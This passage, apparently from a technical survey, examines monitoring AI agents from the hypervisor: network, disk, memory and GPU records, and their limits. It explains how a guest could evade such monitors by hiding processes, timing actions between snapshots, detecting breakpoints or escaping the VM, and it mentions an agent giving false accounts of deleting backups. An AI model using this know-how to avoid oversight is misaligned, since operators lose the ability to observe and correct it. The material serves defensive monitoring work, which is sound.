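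**Capture inside the guest.** Zheng and colleagues consider AgentSight's hooks on encryption functions more efficient and manageable than packet capture or a proxy. This method is the easiest of the three to restrict to the agent's own process, so it can avoid capturing other users' traffic. But it depends on the guest's kernel, and VMRay points out that hooks miss programs that include their own encryption code. Some browsers and web servers can also save their session keys to a file for a monitor to read, but an agent that controls the program can turn this off.

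For most agents, a proxy is the best of these choices because the operator already controls the guest's certificates, and reading keys from memory is much more work. Reading keys from memory makes more sense for malware, which might notice a proxy and behave differently.

### Watching the virtual disk

The virtual disk works much like the virtual network card. The guest's driver puts a request in a queue, and software on the host carries it out, often on a large file called a disk image. A write request contains a position on the disk and the data to put there, but no file name or process number.

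The monitor can work out the file name from the disk itself. Linux file systems keep a numbered record for each file, called an inode, which lists the file's size, owner and blocks. Directories match names to inode numbers. If the guest writes to block 81,920, inode 1,205 lists that block, and the directory `/home/agent` matches the name `tool` to inode 1,205, then the write changed `/home/agent/tool`. This part of the semantic gap is easier to bridge because file system formats change much less often than the kernel's data structures in memory. But a file's data can reach the disk before the inode that lists its blocks, so the monitor may have to wait before it can name the file.

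The hypervisor can freeze the disk image at one moment and store later writes in a separate file, instead of recording every write. Comparing the two versions shows which files the guest created, changed, renamed or deleted. Deleted files are often recoverable too, since deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until another file overwrites them.

Comparing two disk snapshots shows only the net change. If an agent weakens a security setting, runs a command and restores the setting between snapshots, the settings file will have the same contents in both. A log of every disk write could contain both changes, but only if they reached the disk. Linux typically holds new data in memory for up to about 30 seconds before writing it, so a file that an agent creates and deletes within a few seconds may never reach the disk. Disk records are even worse evidence of what an agent read,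 because Linux serves repeated reads from memory.

If the guest encrypts its own disk, the monitor gets only the positions and sizes of the writes. The key is in the guest's memory while the disk is in use, so the hypervisor can usually find it there. *Extracting Secrets from Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2019) describes doing this even when the processor encrypted the guest's memory, by using an existing attack on that encryption. The attack typically recovered the disk key within 7 to 13 seconds of a disk write. An operator can avoid the problem by encrypting the disk image on the host instead, which protects it from thieves but leaves it readable to the monitor. The monitor's copies need the same protection, since they can include private documents and files the user thought were gone.

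### Devices attached directly to the guest

An operator can also attach a physical network card or disk directly to a guest, usually for speed. The guest's driver then puts its requests in the device's queue, and the device reads and writes the guest's memory. The hypervisor limits which memory the device can reach but doesn't handle individual requests. The packets also skip the host's switch, so there is no tap device to copy them from.

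A DPU can restore much of this view. It gives the guest what looks like its own network card, but handles the packets itself and can copy them or produce flow records. It can also provide a virtual disk and record the writes. AWS offers packet copying even for some "bare metal" machines, on which the customer's operating system runs without a hypervisor, so packet copying doesn't have to involve a hypervisor or let one affect the guest's speed.

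A DPU can't identify which process sent a packet and, like the host's switch, can't read encrypted traffic. It also records only what passes through it. NVIDIA's newest design extends the DPU's control to the network cards that connect GPUs in different machines, but GPUs can also exchange data over dedicated links such as NVLink, which may bypass the DPU. This gap matters mainly for model-in-guest, where a large model may be spread over several GPUs.

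### One action in four records

Suppose an agent in `/home/agent` downloads a program and runs it with one command:

`curl -o tool https://files.example/tool && chmod +x tool && ./tool`

The program is 1,000,000 bytes long, so it fills 245 disk blocks of 4,096 bytes each. A monitor that collected all four kinds of record would have the following:

| Record | What it contains | Fields that link it to the others |
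|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10.0.0.5, port 51,000, receives slightly more than 1,000,000 bytes from 203.0.113.20, port 443 | Both addresses and ports |
| Memory | Process 940, `curl`, has that connection open and is writing to inode 1,205 | Both addresses and ports, process number, inode number |
| System calls | Process 940 connects to 203.0.113.20 and writes `/home/agent/tool`; process 942 runs that file | Process number, server's address and port, file path |
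| Disk writes | 245 new blocks belong to inode 1,205, named `/home/agent/tool` | Inode number, file path |

The socket record in memory links the packets to process 940 because it has both ports. The packets don't identify the process, and the `connect` call doesn't contain the guest's own port, which the kernel chooses. The system calls link the process to the file's path, and the inode links the path to the blocks on disk. The monitor can then read the downloaded program from the disk, even if it never decrypted the traffic.

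The monitor has to read the socket record while the connection is open, for example during the VM exit for a later system call on that connection.

Each record also needs an accurate time, because the kernel reuses process numbers, ports and inode numbers. If all four records come from outside the guest, the host can stamp them with one clock that the agent can't change. Cloud providers' flow records are less exact. AWS's start times can be up to 60 seconds late, and a busy agent may open many connections in that time. Some networks also replace a guest's address with a shared one as packets leave, so the monitor should record packets before that happens.

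If the agent instead ran `curl https://files.example/script | sh`, the script would pass straight from the download to the shell. It doesn't need to be written to disk, so the monitor would lose the disk record. The monitor could still get the script's text from the system calls that pass it from `curl` to `sh`.

### Traffic to permitted services

Many operators let an agent contact only approved services, such as a code-hosting site. If the agent uploads a private file to a stranger's project on that site, the packets go to the same addresses and ports as its normal work. The flow record may show a large upload, but it would also show one when an agent submits a finished program. VMRay notes that attackers very often misuse legitimate websites to host malware. OpenAI's agents also had ordinary reasons to contact the package server they used as a message board before the Hugging Face incident.

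A proxy that decrypts the traffic could allow uploads only to the user's own projects. Somebody would have to write such a rule for each service and update it as the service changed. Rules about the content of uploads are easier to get around, since an agent can encrypt a file before uploading it. The system-call records might then show that the same process had read the private file shortly before the upload, but that is normal for an agent that works on someone's private files.

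## Why can the guest not easily suppress the monitor?

Records of memory, system calls, packets and disk writes are of little use if the agent can switch off the recording or falsify it. An agent with root access can do both to a monitor inside the guest. The case for moving the monitor outside rests on the three properties of hypervisors that Garfinkel and Rosenblum relied on:

1. Isolation: software in the guest can't change anything outside the guest, so it can't reach the monitor's code or its records.
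2. Inspection: the monitor can read all the guest's memory, registers and device state without help from guest software.
3. Interposition: the hypervisor takes control whenever a chosen event occurs, whether or not guest software cooperates.
4. Therefore, guest software can't stop the monitor, erase its records or prevent it from recording the chosen events, even if that software controls the guest's kernel.

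This conclusion applies only to the raw data. The monitor may still misinterpret that data, and the most serious objection concerns interpretation. Isolation also fails if the hypervisor has a flaw that guest software can exploit.

### How the hardware protects the monitor

Isolation comes mainly from the hypervisor's second-level page tables, which map guest page numbers to real ones. Suppose the monitor is in real page 20,000. An agent that controls the guest's kernel can rewrite the guest's page tables, but those only map to guest page numbers. If no entry in the hypervisor's tables maps to real page 20,000, the agent has no address it could use to read or change the monitor.

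The hypervisor also keeps its list of events that cause a VM exit in memory the guest can't reach. When one of these events occurs, the processor itself switches to the hypervisor, without running any guest code in between. By contrast, root can replace a hook in the guest's kernel.

Some monitors give up part of this protection because they change something inside the guest. Nitro, for example, disables the system-call instruction through one of the guest's registers, and it would stop receiving events if guest software could restore that register. Pfoh, Schneider and Eckert warned about this problem in *Exploiting the x86 Architecture to Derive Virtual Machine State Information*, a year before they described Nitro. They recommended that the hypervisor check such changes regularly or, where the processor allows it, request a VM exit whenever guest software tries to access the register.

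### Stopping the monitor or erasing its records

The argument for monitoring from the hypervisor is strongest on suppression, because the guest contains no monitoring process to kill and no log file to delete. An agent could still try to harm the monitor through the data the monitor reads, so Garfinkel and Rosenblum treat everything from the guest as "tainted". For example, a monitor may follow the process list until it returns to the first record. If someone has corrupted the list so that it never returns there, a carelessly written monitor will loop forever. An attacker might also use badly formed data to exploit a programming error in the monitor and take it over. Livewire was exposed to this risk because it used a crash-dump tool written in C, a language in which such errors are common.

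Livewire limited the possible damage by running the tool as a separate process that could only read the guest's memory and registers. If the tool stopped responding, the rest of Livewire could kill and restart it. Each periodic check also had a time limit, so one faulty check couldn't delay the others.

Even if the monitor crashes, the agent doesn't have to run unobserved. The hypervisor can pause the guest at an important event and resume it only when the monitor allows it. If the monitor crashes, the guest stays paused, which engineers call "failing closed". When a monitor inside the guest crashes, the other programs usually keep running.

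A hypervisor can also pause the guest when the monitor falls behind and resume it once the monitor catches up, whereas gVisor drops records. An agent could then halt its own guest by generating too many events. That would be a serious problem on a machine that serves customers, but it's usually acceptable on one that only runs an agent's commands.

The monitor's records have the same protection as its code, and they are safer if the monitor immediately sends them to another computer. But this protection covers guest data only after the monitor has copied it. A program can overwrite a stolen password in its own memory before the next snapshot, leaving the monitor with no record of it.

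### Hiding activity

Moving a monitor outside the guest doesn't help much if it reads the same easily altered list as the guest's own tools. Srivastava, Singh and Giffin demonstrated this in *Secure Observation of Kernel Behavior* using XenAccess, an early open-source introspection library. With control of a guest's kernel, they removed a process from the list that the monitoring program read. The process kept running because Linux used a different list to schedule processes. They hid a kernel module in a similar way. Both methods were already well-known ways to deceive tools inside the guest.

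They also hid files from XenAccess's disk monitor by keeping them on a disk that existed only in the guest's memory. The monitor worked as designed, but the guest never wrote the files to the virtual disk.

A more thorough monitor can find the hidden process by searching all of memory, as VMwatcher did on Windows. But a full search takes time, so monitors usually run one only every few seconds. Jain and colleagues cite a system that needed 50 milliseconds per search and ran one every five seconds to keep the overhead at 1 percent, which left 4.95 seconds between searches.

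Software that can predict the next search could restore the kernel's data just before it begins. Starting searches at random times makes this harder. Monitors that use VM exits avoid the gaps between searches, but only for the events they cover. A good design might therefore combine occasional searches with a VM exit for each new program.

### Supplying false data

The main objection to this argument is that a monitor can read every byte correctly and still produce a false result. Jain and colleagues found in 2014 that existing solutions to the semantic gap assumed a benign guest kernel, yet researchers had moved monitors outside the guest because an attacker might control its kernel.

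Jain and colleagues divide the semantic gap into two problems. The "weak" problem is the engineering work of identifying processes and files from raw bytes when the kernel behaves normally, and they considered it largely solved. The "strong" problem is doing the same when an attacker controls the kernel and may have arranged it to mislead the monitor, and they knew of no solution.

The assumption takes a different form in each technique:

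| How the monitor interprets memory | What it assumes about the guest |
|---|---|
| Experts write definitions of the kernel's data structures | The kernel is a known version, and nobody has altered it to mislead the monitor |
| A tool learns the structures from source code or a clean copy | The kernel behaves as it did when the tool learned, and any tampering lasts until the next search |
| Code placed in the guest reports to the monitor | The kernel runs this code and gives it accurate information |
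| A second machine runs the inspection code | The guest's kernel behaves exactly like the second machine's |

In the earlier process list example, the monitor read each process's name from byte 400 of its record. If an attacker altered the kernel to use a name stored elsewhere and left a harmless name at byte 400, the monitor would report the harmless name. Isolation and inspection would both have worked, since the monitor would be intact and would have read the guest's memory correctly.

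False data can also break the links between records. Jain and colleagues point out that a malicious kernel module could send data without using an ordinary network connection. A monitor at the tap device would still capture the packets, but without a matching socket record, the operator would not know which process had sent them.

When monitoring an AI agent, it is reasonable to assume that the guest's kernel is benign at the start of a run, because the operator normally builds the guest's disk image. That assumption becomes unsafe if the agent gains control of the kernel, as an agent with root access often can. The operator can protect the kernel from changes or use a monitor that relies less on the kernel's data.

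### Protecting the kernel's code

The hypervisor can use the second-level page tables to make every page of kernel memory either writable or executable, but never both. To add code to the kernel, an attacker must first write it to memory, and the processor won't run it from a writable page. SecVisor and NICKLE, two systems that Jain and colleagues describe, follow this rule. SecVisor makes new kernel code executable only if an administrator has approved it.

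In Garfinkel and Rosenblum's tests of Livewire, write protection stopped all the kernel backdoors they tried, which came from public sources. It caused no measurable slowdown when nothing tried to change the protected memory.

Approving code in advance suits AI agents well because an agent's operator can decide which kernel modules the guest needs and refuse all others, whereas an administrator of ordinary computers may have to judge drivers from many companies. The agent could still have root access for everyday tasks such as installing programs and starting services.

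The kernel's data is harder to protect. Much of it contains function pointers, which are addresses of code that the kernel will run later. An attacker who changes one can redirect the kernel without changing any code. Many of these pointers should never change, but they share pages with data that changes constantly. For example, a pointer might be next to a file's size. If the hypervisor made that page read-only, every change to the size would cause a VM exit.

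A system called Lares protected such pointers this way, which slowed the guest substantially. HookSafe avoided most of these VM exits by moving the pointers to a separate read-only area, which required changes to the kernel. Its developers found the pointers by observing a running kernel, so they could have missed any that the kernel didn't use during that time.

An attacker can also change ordinary data, such as the links in the process list, without touching code or function pointers. The crash-tested signatures described earlier help against this because they rely on fields that the kernel needs. A well-made signature finds every record the kernel could use, although it may also match unrelated data.

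Such a signature can reveal that a process exists, but much of the information in its record may still be false. For example, an attacker can change the process name without crashing anything. The method also works only if the kernel's code is protected, because an attacker who can change that code can make the kernel work without a field that the signature relies on.

### Relying on the processor

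Pfoh and colleagues suggest starting from facts that the processor's design guarantees. An attacker can't make the processor stop using one of its registers, but may be able to alter the kernel so that it no longer uses a variable the monitor watches.

The system-call table, for example, tells the kernel which function handles each call number. Livewire could make this table read-only, but an altered kernel might use a second table and leave the original intact. Pfoh and colleagues propose that the monitor start with the register that leads to the kernel's system-call code. They call this register an "anchor" for what the monitor knows about the kernel. From there, the monitor checks the system-call code, finds the table the code uses, and checks that table and the functions it lists. To substitute another table, an attacker would have to change something along this path.

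A process with its own memory can't run until the kernel puts the location of its page tables in the CR3 register. The hypervisor can set the processor to trigger a VM exit each time this register changes. If a process is missing from the kernel's list but its page tables keep appearing in CR3, the monitor has evidence that someone has hidden the process.

Pfoh and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware alone provides limited information. CR3 doesn't contain a process's name, and if an address stops appearing in CR3, the process may have ended or just be waiting. Malicious code can also run inside an existing process or in the kernel without a new address appearing.

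Litty (2010), in *Architectural Introspection and Applications*, applied the same principle to program code. His system, Patagonix, identifies code when it runs, using the processor's memory permissions and a database of hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from known programs. It works as follows:

1. The hypervisor marks all the guest's memory as non-executable.
2. When the guest first tries to run code from a page, a VM exit occurs and the hypervisor pauses the guest.
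3. Patagonix compares the page with its database. It reports which program the code belongs to, or that the code is unknown.
4. The hypervisor makes the page executable but read-only, and resumes the guest.
5. If the guest later writes to the page, the hypervisor makes it writable but non-executable. The next attempt to run code from it starts again at step 2.

The pause in step 2 prevents other guest software from changing the code after it is checked but before it runs. Patagonix requires information about the file formats of programs, but not about how the kernel arranges its data. Litty tested it on Windows XP and two versions of Linux.

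Litty calls a monitor "tamper-evident" if it either gives complete and accurate information or reports that its information is incomplete. Patagonix meets this standard for the code it covers. An attacker can make it report unknown code, but can't make it report a malicious program as a legitimate one, as long as the database and hypervisor are sound.

Patagonix's reports would be less informative when monitoring an AI agent. The processor runs the Python interpreter, which reads a Python script as data, so Patagonix would report only the interpreter, whatever the script did. It would report a program the agent had just compiled as unknown, and an agent that develops software might cause hundreds of these reports a day. Patagonix would be more useful for checking the guest's kernel, where unknown code should be rare.

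### Wizard

After deceiving XenAccess, Srivastava and colleagues built Wizard, a monitor that doesn't rely on the contents of the guest's memory. It watches the system calls that programs make to the kernel and the hardware requests that the kernel makes to the hypervisor. If an attacker has added a hidden function to the kernel, an ordinary system call may lead to additional hardware requests.

Wizard ran on Xen, with a Linux kernel modified to make explicit requests to the hypervisor. It used CR3 to match each request to a system call by the same process. During a training period with a clean kernel, it learned which requests normally followed each kind of call. It then looked for sequences that hadn't occurred in training.

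Srivastava and colleagues tested Wizard with a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The keylogger was a kernel module that changed how the kernel handled `read`, the call programs use to get keyboard input, and copied the input to a hidden file. In training, typing had produced four sequences of hardware requests, none with more than two requests. With the keylogger installed, typing produced eight sequences, of which four were new and the longest had five requests. The keylogger left this trace outside the guest even though it controlled how the guest's kernel handled `read`.

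Wizard's overhead ranged from zero for converting a video to 25 percent for copying a large file. Compiling a Linux kernel took 16 percent longer. These figures are rough because times on Xen varied widely with or without Wizard.

One keylogger is weak evidence that the method works in general, and Srivastava and colleagues hadn't yet studied false alarms systematically. They expected Wizard to work best against attacks that add file or network activity, and less well against those that only change data in memory or skip something the kernel normally does. Most current guests use the processor's virtualization features instead of explicit requests to the hypervisor, so Wizard would have to learn patterns of VM exits.

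Wizard still needs a clean kernel for training, and its alarm reveals little about what an agent has done. It can show that `read` is behaving strangely, but not which private file the agent copied. Patagonix and the CR3 check have similar limits. In general, the less a monitor relies on the kernel's data, the less it can reveal about files, connections and processes.

### Looking for contradictions

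These methods work better together because a monitor can use the kernel's data for detail and check it against the hardware. If the process list contains nothing suspicious, but CR3 shows an unlisted process and the tap device captures packets with no matching socket, the monitor can detect that the guest's data is incomplete, even if it cannot determine which record is right. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to make all these records agree, including those made outside the guest.

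Jain and colleagues recommend looking for contradictions like these for as long as a guest runs, as well as comparing its kernel with a clean copy. As with VMwatcher's comparisons, the monitor should check again before raising an alarm.

They also suggest modifying the guest's kernel to help with its own inspection. A system called InkTag did something similar to protect a trusted program from a malicious kernel. When the program requested a file mapping from the kernel, the program also reported the request to the hypervisor. The kernel then had to identify for the hypervisor which page-table changes served that request. The hypervisor checked that each change was in the right place and that the data matched stored hashes of the file.

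InkTag trusted the program, but an operator can't trust an agent's programs in the same way. Operators of AI agents are still well placed to try having the guest's kernel report to the hypervisor, because they choose that kernel and can modify it. The difficulty is finding reports that the hypervisor can check without already trusting the kernel.

### Noticing the monitor

Guest software can probably tell that it's in a virtual machine. Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought this almost impossible to hide, because some operations take a different amount of time than on a physical computer. But an AI agent that detects a virtual machine learns little about whether it's being monitored, since developers routinely run agents in virtual machines with or without outside monitoring.

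The monitor can also affect timing. Reading a large part of the guest's memory disturbs the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data), which can slow the guest's next writes. A pause for a snapshot can show up as missing time on the guest's clock. Breakpoints are even easier to notice. In Dangl and colleagues' tests, a breakpoint made `getpid` hundreds of times slower, so a program that timed this call would almost certainly notice.

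This timing could also reveal something about other guests on a shared computer. If a monitor searches several guests in turn, one guest might notice when it is searched and use the time between searches to infer how busy the others are. Jain and colleagues raise this possibility but say it's unclear whether anyone could exploit it.

Noticing a monitor doesn't stop it from recording, but it can help an agent hide. An agent that knew when searches happened could act between them, and one that knew when monitoring was off could wait until then to act. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping monitoring on throughout every run and varying the times of searches, so that even an agent that knows it is being monitored can't tell when it would be safe to act.

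### How far to trust the hypervisor

All these defences depend on the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Here it includes the processor, the hypervisor and any host software that could change the monitor or its records.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum gave several reasons to expect fewer flaws in a hypervisor than in an operating system. The hypervisor's interface to guests is simpler. It mainly has to keep guests apart, while an operating system also has to let programs share files and other resources safely. A hypervisor can also be much smaller. They cited two research hypervisors with about 30,000 lines of code each.

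Widely used hypervisors are larger. Jain and colleagues compared Xen with Linux in 2014:

| | Xen | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.5 million | 12 million |
| Reported vulnerabilities, January 2006 to March 2014 | 24 | 903 |
| Vulnerabilities per million lines | 48 | 75 |

The last row, calculated from the other two, suggests that Xen's advantage came mostly from its smaller size, since the rates per line were much closer than the totals. The rates are rough because the vulnerability counts cover all versions from those eight years, while the line counts cover one version of each program. Researchers may also have searched Linux more thoroughly. Both programs have changed a lot since 2014, so the table is historical evidence for the argument and doesn't measure today's risk.

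The comparison is also less favourable to KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. A KVM host's trusted computing base includes much of that kernel, along with QEMU or a similar program. A guest can't interact directly with most of this code, so the danger is smaller than the code's total size suggests. But a flaw in the parts a guest can reach may be enough for an escape, where software in the guest gains access to the host.

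Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected flaws to be most likely in the device drivers that virtual devices rely on. Researchers have since found serious flaws in virtual devices themselves, such as QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller in 2015 and a VMware network card in 2018. An operator can reduce this risk by removing every virtual device the agent doesn't need.

The monitor also adds to the trusted computing base. Every change to the hypervisor to support monitoring could introduce a flaw, so Garfinkel and Rosenblum kept their changes small and the complicated analysis outside the hypervisor.

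*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that in the company's test an AI model escaped from a fully updated virtual machine but failed to escape from one with a deliberately minimal hypervisor layer. Operators therefore can't assume that a virtual machine will contain an agent with strong hacking skills.

An agent that escaped and gained control of the host could stop the monitor, delete the records stored on the host and falsify new ones. Records already on another computer would survive if the agent couldn't use the host's access to delete them. They could contain evidence of the escape, which has to begin inside the guest while the monitor is still working. Some designs put the monitor on separate processor cores or a DPU, so that controlling the host's main software wouldn't automatically give an agent control of the monitor.

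## What does a monitor outside the guest fail to see?

The monitor records only what happens in the guest's memory, on its virtual processors and through its devices, even if an agent can't switch it off. It therefore often misses the agent's reasons, the contents of a GPU and the effects of a request to a distant server. It can also miss events inside the guest when they happen between two snapshots or when the processor encrypts the guest's memory.

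### The reasons for an action

Suppose an agent in a tools-only guest deletes a folder of backups. A monitor in the hypervisor could record the command, the process that ran it and every deleted file. But the guest receives only the command, so these records would be the same whether the user had asked for the deletion, the agent had confused two folders, or the agent wanted to stop anyone from undoing its work.

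With harness-in-guest, the monitor can look for an explanation in the conversation, but the explanation may be incomplete because some companies send customers only a summary or an encrypted copy of a model's reasoning. With model-in-guest, the monitor can often find the full text of the reasoning in main memory.

A model's written reasoning can also be wrong. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for a hypervisor that isolates dangerous models, discusses this problem. Models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording, and their written reasoning may not match how they reached an answer. They can also invent facts in their explanations, just as they can in their answers.

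Another kind of monitor reads activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network calculates while it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier on activations from known examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and then apply it to new activations. The classifier doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it may fail on cases unlike its training examples, and it needs access to the computer that runs the model.

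In the backup example, the three kinds of monitor could establish different things:

| What the monitor reads | Where it gets this | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, system calls and disk writes | The hypervisor beneath the guest | Which process deleted which files, and when |
| Written reasoning | The harness or the service that runs the model | The reason the model gave |
| Activations | The GPUs that run the model | Whether the model's internal state resembled known examples of deception |

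The hypervisor's record and the agent's own account are most useful together. If the agent deleted the backups but wrote that it had only listed them, the hypervisor's record would prove this false. But if the agent admitted the deletion and gave a plausible reason, the hypervisor's record couldn't show whether the reason was sincere.

### GPU memory

A hypervisor usually can't read the activations of a model running in a guest, even though both are on the same machine. The operator often gives the guest direct access to a physical GPU (passthrough). *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2026) notes that passthrough is nearly as fast as using the GPU without virtualization, but that each GPU can then serve only one guest. The activations are in the GPU's own memory, which has its own addresses, so a snapshot of the guest's main memory doesn't include them.

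GPU memory typically contains the model's weights, its activations and the key-value cache. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes an order for collecting evidence after an AI incident and puts GPU memory first, because its contents disappear soonest. Activations may last only a fraction of a second before the GPU overwrites them, while the key-value cache can last for much of a conversation. Capturing the weights matters less if the operator already has a copy.

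**Finding the model.** A copy of GPU memory is hard to interpret without a copy of main memory. The weights are in long rows of numbers, and nothing in GPU memory marks where one layer's weights end and the next layer's begin. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, describe a tool called AiP that uses both copies:

1. AiP searches main memory for the Python object that represents the whole model.
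2. It follows references from this object to each layer and notes the shape of the layer's weights.
3. It finds the lower-level record for those weights, which contains a pointer to the numbers themselves, often in GPU memory.
4. It reads the right quantity of numbers from that address and loads them into a new copy of the model.

For example, a layer whose weights form a table of 1,000 rows and 512 columns has 512,000 weights. If each takes four bytes, AiP would read 2,048,000 bytes starting at the pointer's address.

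AiP recovered all the weights of 30 models across three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common neural network frameworks. The recovered models were exactly as accurate as the originals. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours. The largest model had 94.6 million weights, compared with 405 billion in the language model Llama 3.1, so these results don't show that the method would be practical for a large language model. Size may not be the main obstacle, though, because in one version of TensorFlow, a model with 2.8 million weights took slightly longer to recover than the one with 94.6 million.

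Recovering the weights is most useful when they change while the model is in use. Oygenblik and colleagues trained two image classifiers continuously and took ten snapshots, five minutes apart. Partway through, they added training images with a hidden pattern that taught the models to give a wrong answer. In the recovered copies, the pattern worked about 98 percent of the time in one model and 100 percent in the other. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so an operator that measured only accuracy would have missed the pattern's effect.

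Oygenblik and colleagues copied GPU memory just after main memory, so the two copies came from slightly different moments. They still recovered weights, but the gap would be a bigger problem for activations, which change much faster.

A model also needs code that determines how it uses its weights. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) recover this code from main memory too, and compare it with a library of public models. Their tool, Zen, correctly identified the public model behind each of 21 customized models, including a version of Llama 3. A cloud company could use such a tool to investigate which model a customer is running, though an operator that serves its own model already knows. Zen works only if the processor doesn't encrypt memory, so a customer could block it by renting an encrypted guest.

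These are research tools for particular frameworks. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes interpreting AI frameworks' data in main memory as "not yet well supported".

Finding which processes have used the GPU is a simpler task. *A step in a new direction* (Bowen, Case and colleagues, 2024) does this with records that NVIDIA's driver keeps in main memory. Each record starts with a pointer to a description of its type, which points to a class definition with an identifying number. To find the records, the method takes the address of a class definition from the kernel's symbols, searches memory for the type description that points to it, and then searches for records that point to that description.

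NVIDIA has published the source code of one version of its Linux driver, but most users have the closed version, whose symbols have meaningless names. Bowen and colleagues matched the two versions by their identifying numbers. They tested the method on physical computers, so it still needs testing on a guest with an attached GPU. If it works there, a monitor could detect that an agent had started its own GPU program, but not what the program calculated.

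Balzarotti, Di Pietro and Villani studied malware that moves some of its work to Intel GPUs (*The Impact of GPU-Assisted Malware on Memory Forensics*). Some cases could be analysed from main memory alone, but others required the GPU's memory. Bowen and colleagues knew of no real attack in which malware had hidden in a GPU.

**Other ways to observe a GPU.** Someone with physical access to a GPU can sometimes read its memory directly. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on model theft, describes research that obtained both weights and activations this way without disturbing the GPU's work. It also describes research that reconstructed models from the traffic between a computer and its GPU. An operator could in principle use similar methods for monitoring, but they require special equipment.

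*Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* instead modifies the programs that run on the GPU to count their own memory accesses. It then uses machine learning to divide memory into regions with different purposes. This approach relies on the programs being monitored, so it gives up the main advantage of an outside monitor.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test of whether particular data is in GPU memory. A tester fills part of the memory with random data and asks for a result that the GPU can calculate quickly only if the data is still there. A quick, correct answer shows that nobody moved the data, but reveals nothing about the rest of the memory.

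Mickens and colleagues would remove the guest's direct access to the GPU. In their design, the model's software puts each GPU request in memory shared with the hypervisor. The hypervisor checks the request, passes it to the GPU and returns the result. It could therefore inspect the model's activations at each step, and change them or stop the calculation if it found a problem. This would close the gap more completely than the other methods, but it needs specially designed processors and adds work to every GPU request.

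For now, prompts, replies and selected activations are easiest to record in the serving software. The operator would have to protect that software and its records from the agent, as with any other monitor inside the guest.

### Activity between two snapshots

In all three arrangements, a monitor that relies on snapshots can miss a short event. Suppose it takes a snapshot every *T* seconds, and a process runs for *d* seconds, where *d* is less than *T*. If the process starts at a random time, the probability that a snapshot catches it running is:

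P(caught) = d / T

With a snapshot every 5 seconds and a process that lasts a quarter of a second, this is 0.25 / 5 = 0.05, or 5 percent. If an agent runs 20 such processes at independent random times, the probability that the monitor catches at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The monitor has a fairly good chance of detecting that the agent runs processes of this kind, but on average it misses 19 of the 20. If only one of the 20 copied a private file, the monitor would have a 5 percent chance of catching that process.

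More frequent snapshots catch more short-lived processes, but they take more time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a quarter-second process, the monitor would need to take a snapshot about every 0.26 seconds. If each search took 50 milliseconds, searching would take up 19 percent of the time. Many searches are much slower, and Jain and colleagues found reports of some that took several minutes. They conclude that periodic searches reliably find only changes that persist.

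The chance of finding some evidence is higher than the formula gives, because a short-lived process may leave fragments in memory, but this isn't guaranteed.

Event-driven monitoring can detect much of what snapshots miss. If each new program triggered a VM exit, the monitor would record the quarter-second process every time. Packet capture and disk records can also preserve some effects of a process that no snapshot caught.

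GPU activity is harder to monitor from the hypervisor. With passthrough, the guest can send work to the GPU without a VM exit for each request, and the activations may disappear long before the next snapshot. An operator who wants a complete record needs the serving software to save the activations as the GPU produces them.

### Memory that the hypervisor can't read

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX let a customer run a confidential guest, whose memory the hypervisor can't read. They are meant for customers, such as banks and hospitals, that want to rent a computer without trusting the company that owns it. An AI company might use a confidential guest to protect its users' conversations.

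With SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts each guest's private memory with a key it creates for that guest. It also keeps a table of the guest's pages and uses it to block changes from outside. On a VM exit, it saves the guest's registers in private memory. This affects all three arrangements, because the hypervisor can't take a useful snapshot, put a breakpoint in the guest's kernel or read the arguments of a system call.

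The 2019 attack that extracted disk keys from encrypted guests relied on a weakness in an earlier version of AMD's technology. Newer versions such as SEV-SNP have fixed it, according to *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024).

The hypervisor still handles a confidential guest's network and disk requests, so a monitor can copy the packets and disk writes. But it can't take the encryption keys from the guest's memory, so it would usually need a proxy to read the traffic. A company that owns the computer and runs the guests can avoid this problem by using ordinary guests. A company that rents confidential guests needs another way to inspect them.

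Schwarz and Rossow's system, 00SEVen, lets a guest's owner inspect the guest without letting the cloud company do so. SEV-SNP divides a guest into four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3 and separate from the processor's rings. Software at level 0 can reach all of the guest's private memory and decides which parts of it the other levels can use. 00SEVen puts a small inspection program at level 0 and the operating system at level 1. An AI agent that controls the guest's kernel runs at level 1, so it can't change the inspection program.

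The owner inspects the guest from another computer:

1. The owner's computer opens an encrypted connection to the inspection program. The processor provides a signed report that identifies the software the guest started with and the privilege level of the program that requested the report. The owner can therefore detect an imitation at level 1.
2. The owner asks to pause the guest's operating system. The inspection program passes this request to the hypervisor, then changes a setting in the operating system's saved registers so that the processor refuses to run it.
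3. The owner requests pages of memory or register values. The inspection program sends them, and LibVMI on the owner's computer interprets them.
4. The inspection program restores the setting and asks the hypervisor to resume the operating system.

The setting in step 2 is necessary because the hypervisor, which the owner doesn't trust, decides when each part of the guest runs. If the hypervisor ignores the request to pause, the inspection program can't change the setting, so the inspection stalls and this alerts the owner.

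The owner can also ask the inspection program to watch a page, such as the one that contains the system-call table. The inspection program then removes the operating system's permission to write to that page. If the operating system tries to write to it anyway, the inspection program alerts the owner and waits. If the owner lets the guest continue, the inspection program carries out the write itself. It doesn't restore the permission even briefly, because the hypervisor could then let the operating system keep running with the page unprotected.

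Schwarz and Rossow compared 00SEVen with KVMi, an introspection system for ordinary guests on KVM. They ran ten kinds of check, including listing processes, open files and kernel modules, 50 times each.

| Task | KVMi, on the same computer | 00SEVen, from another computer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of check, median times | 68 to 151 ms | 69 to 204 ms |
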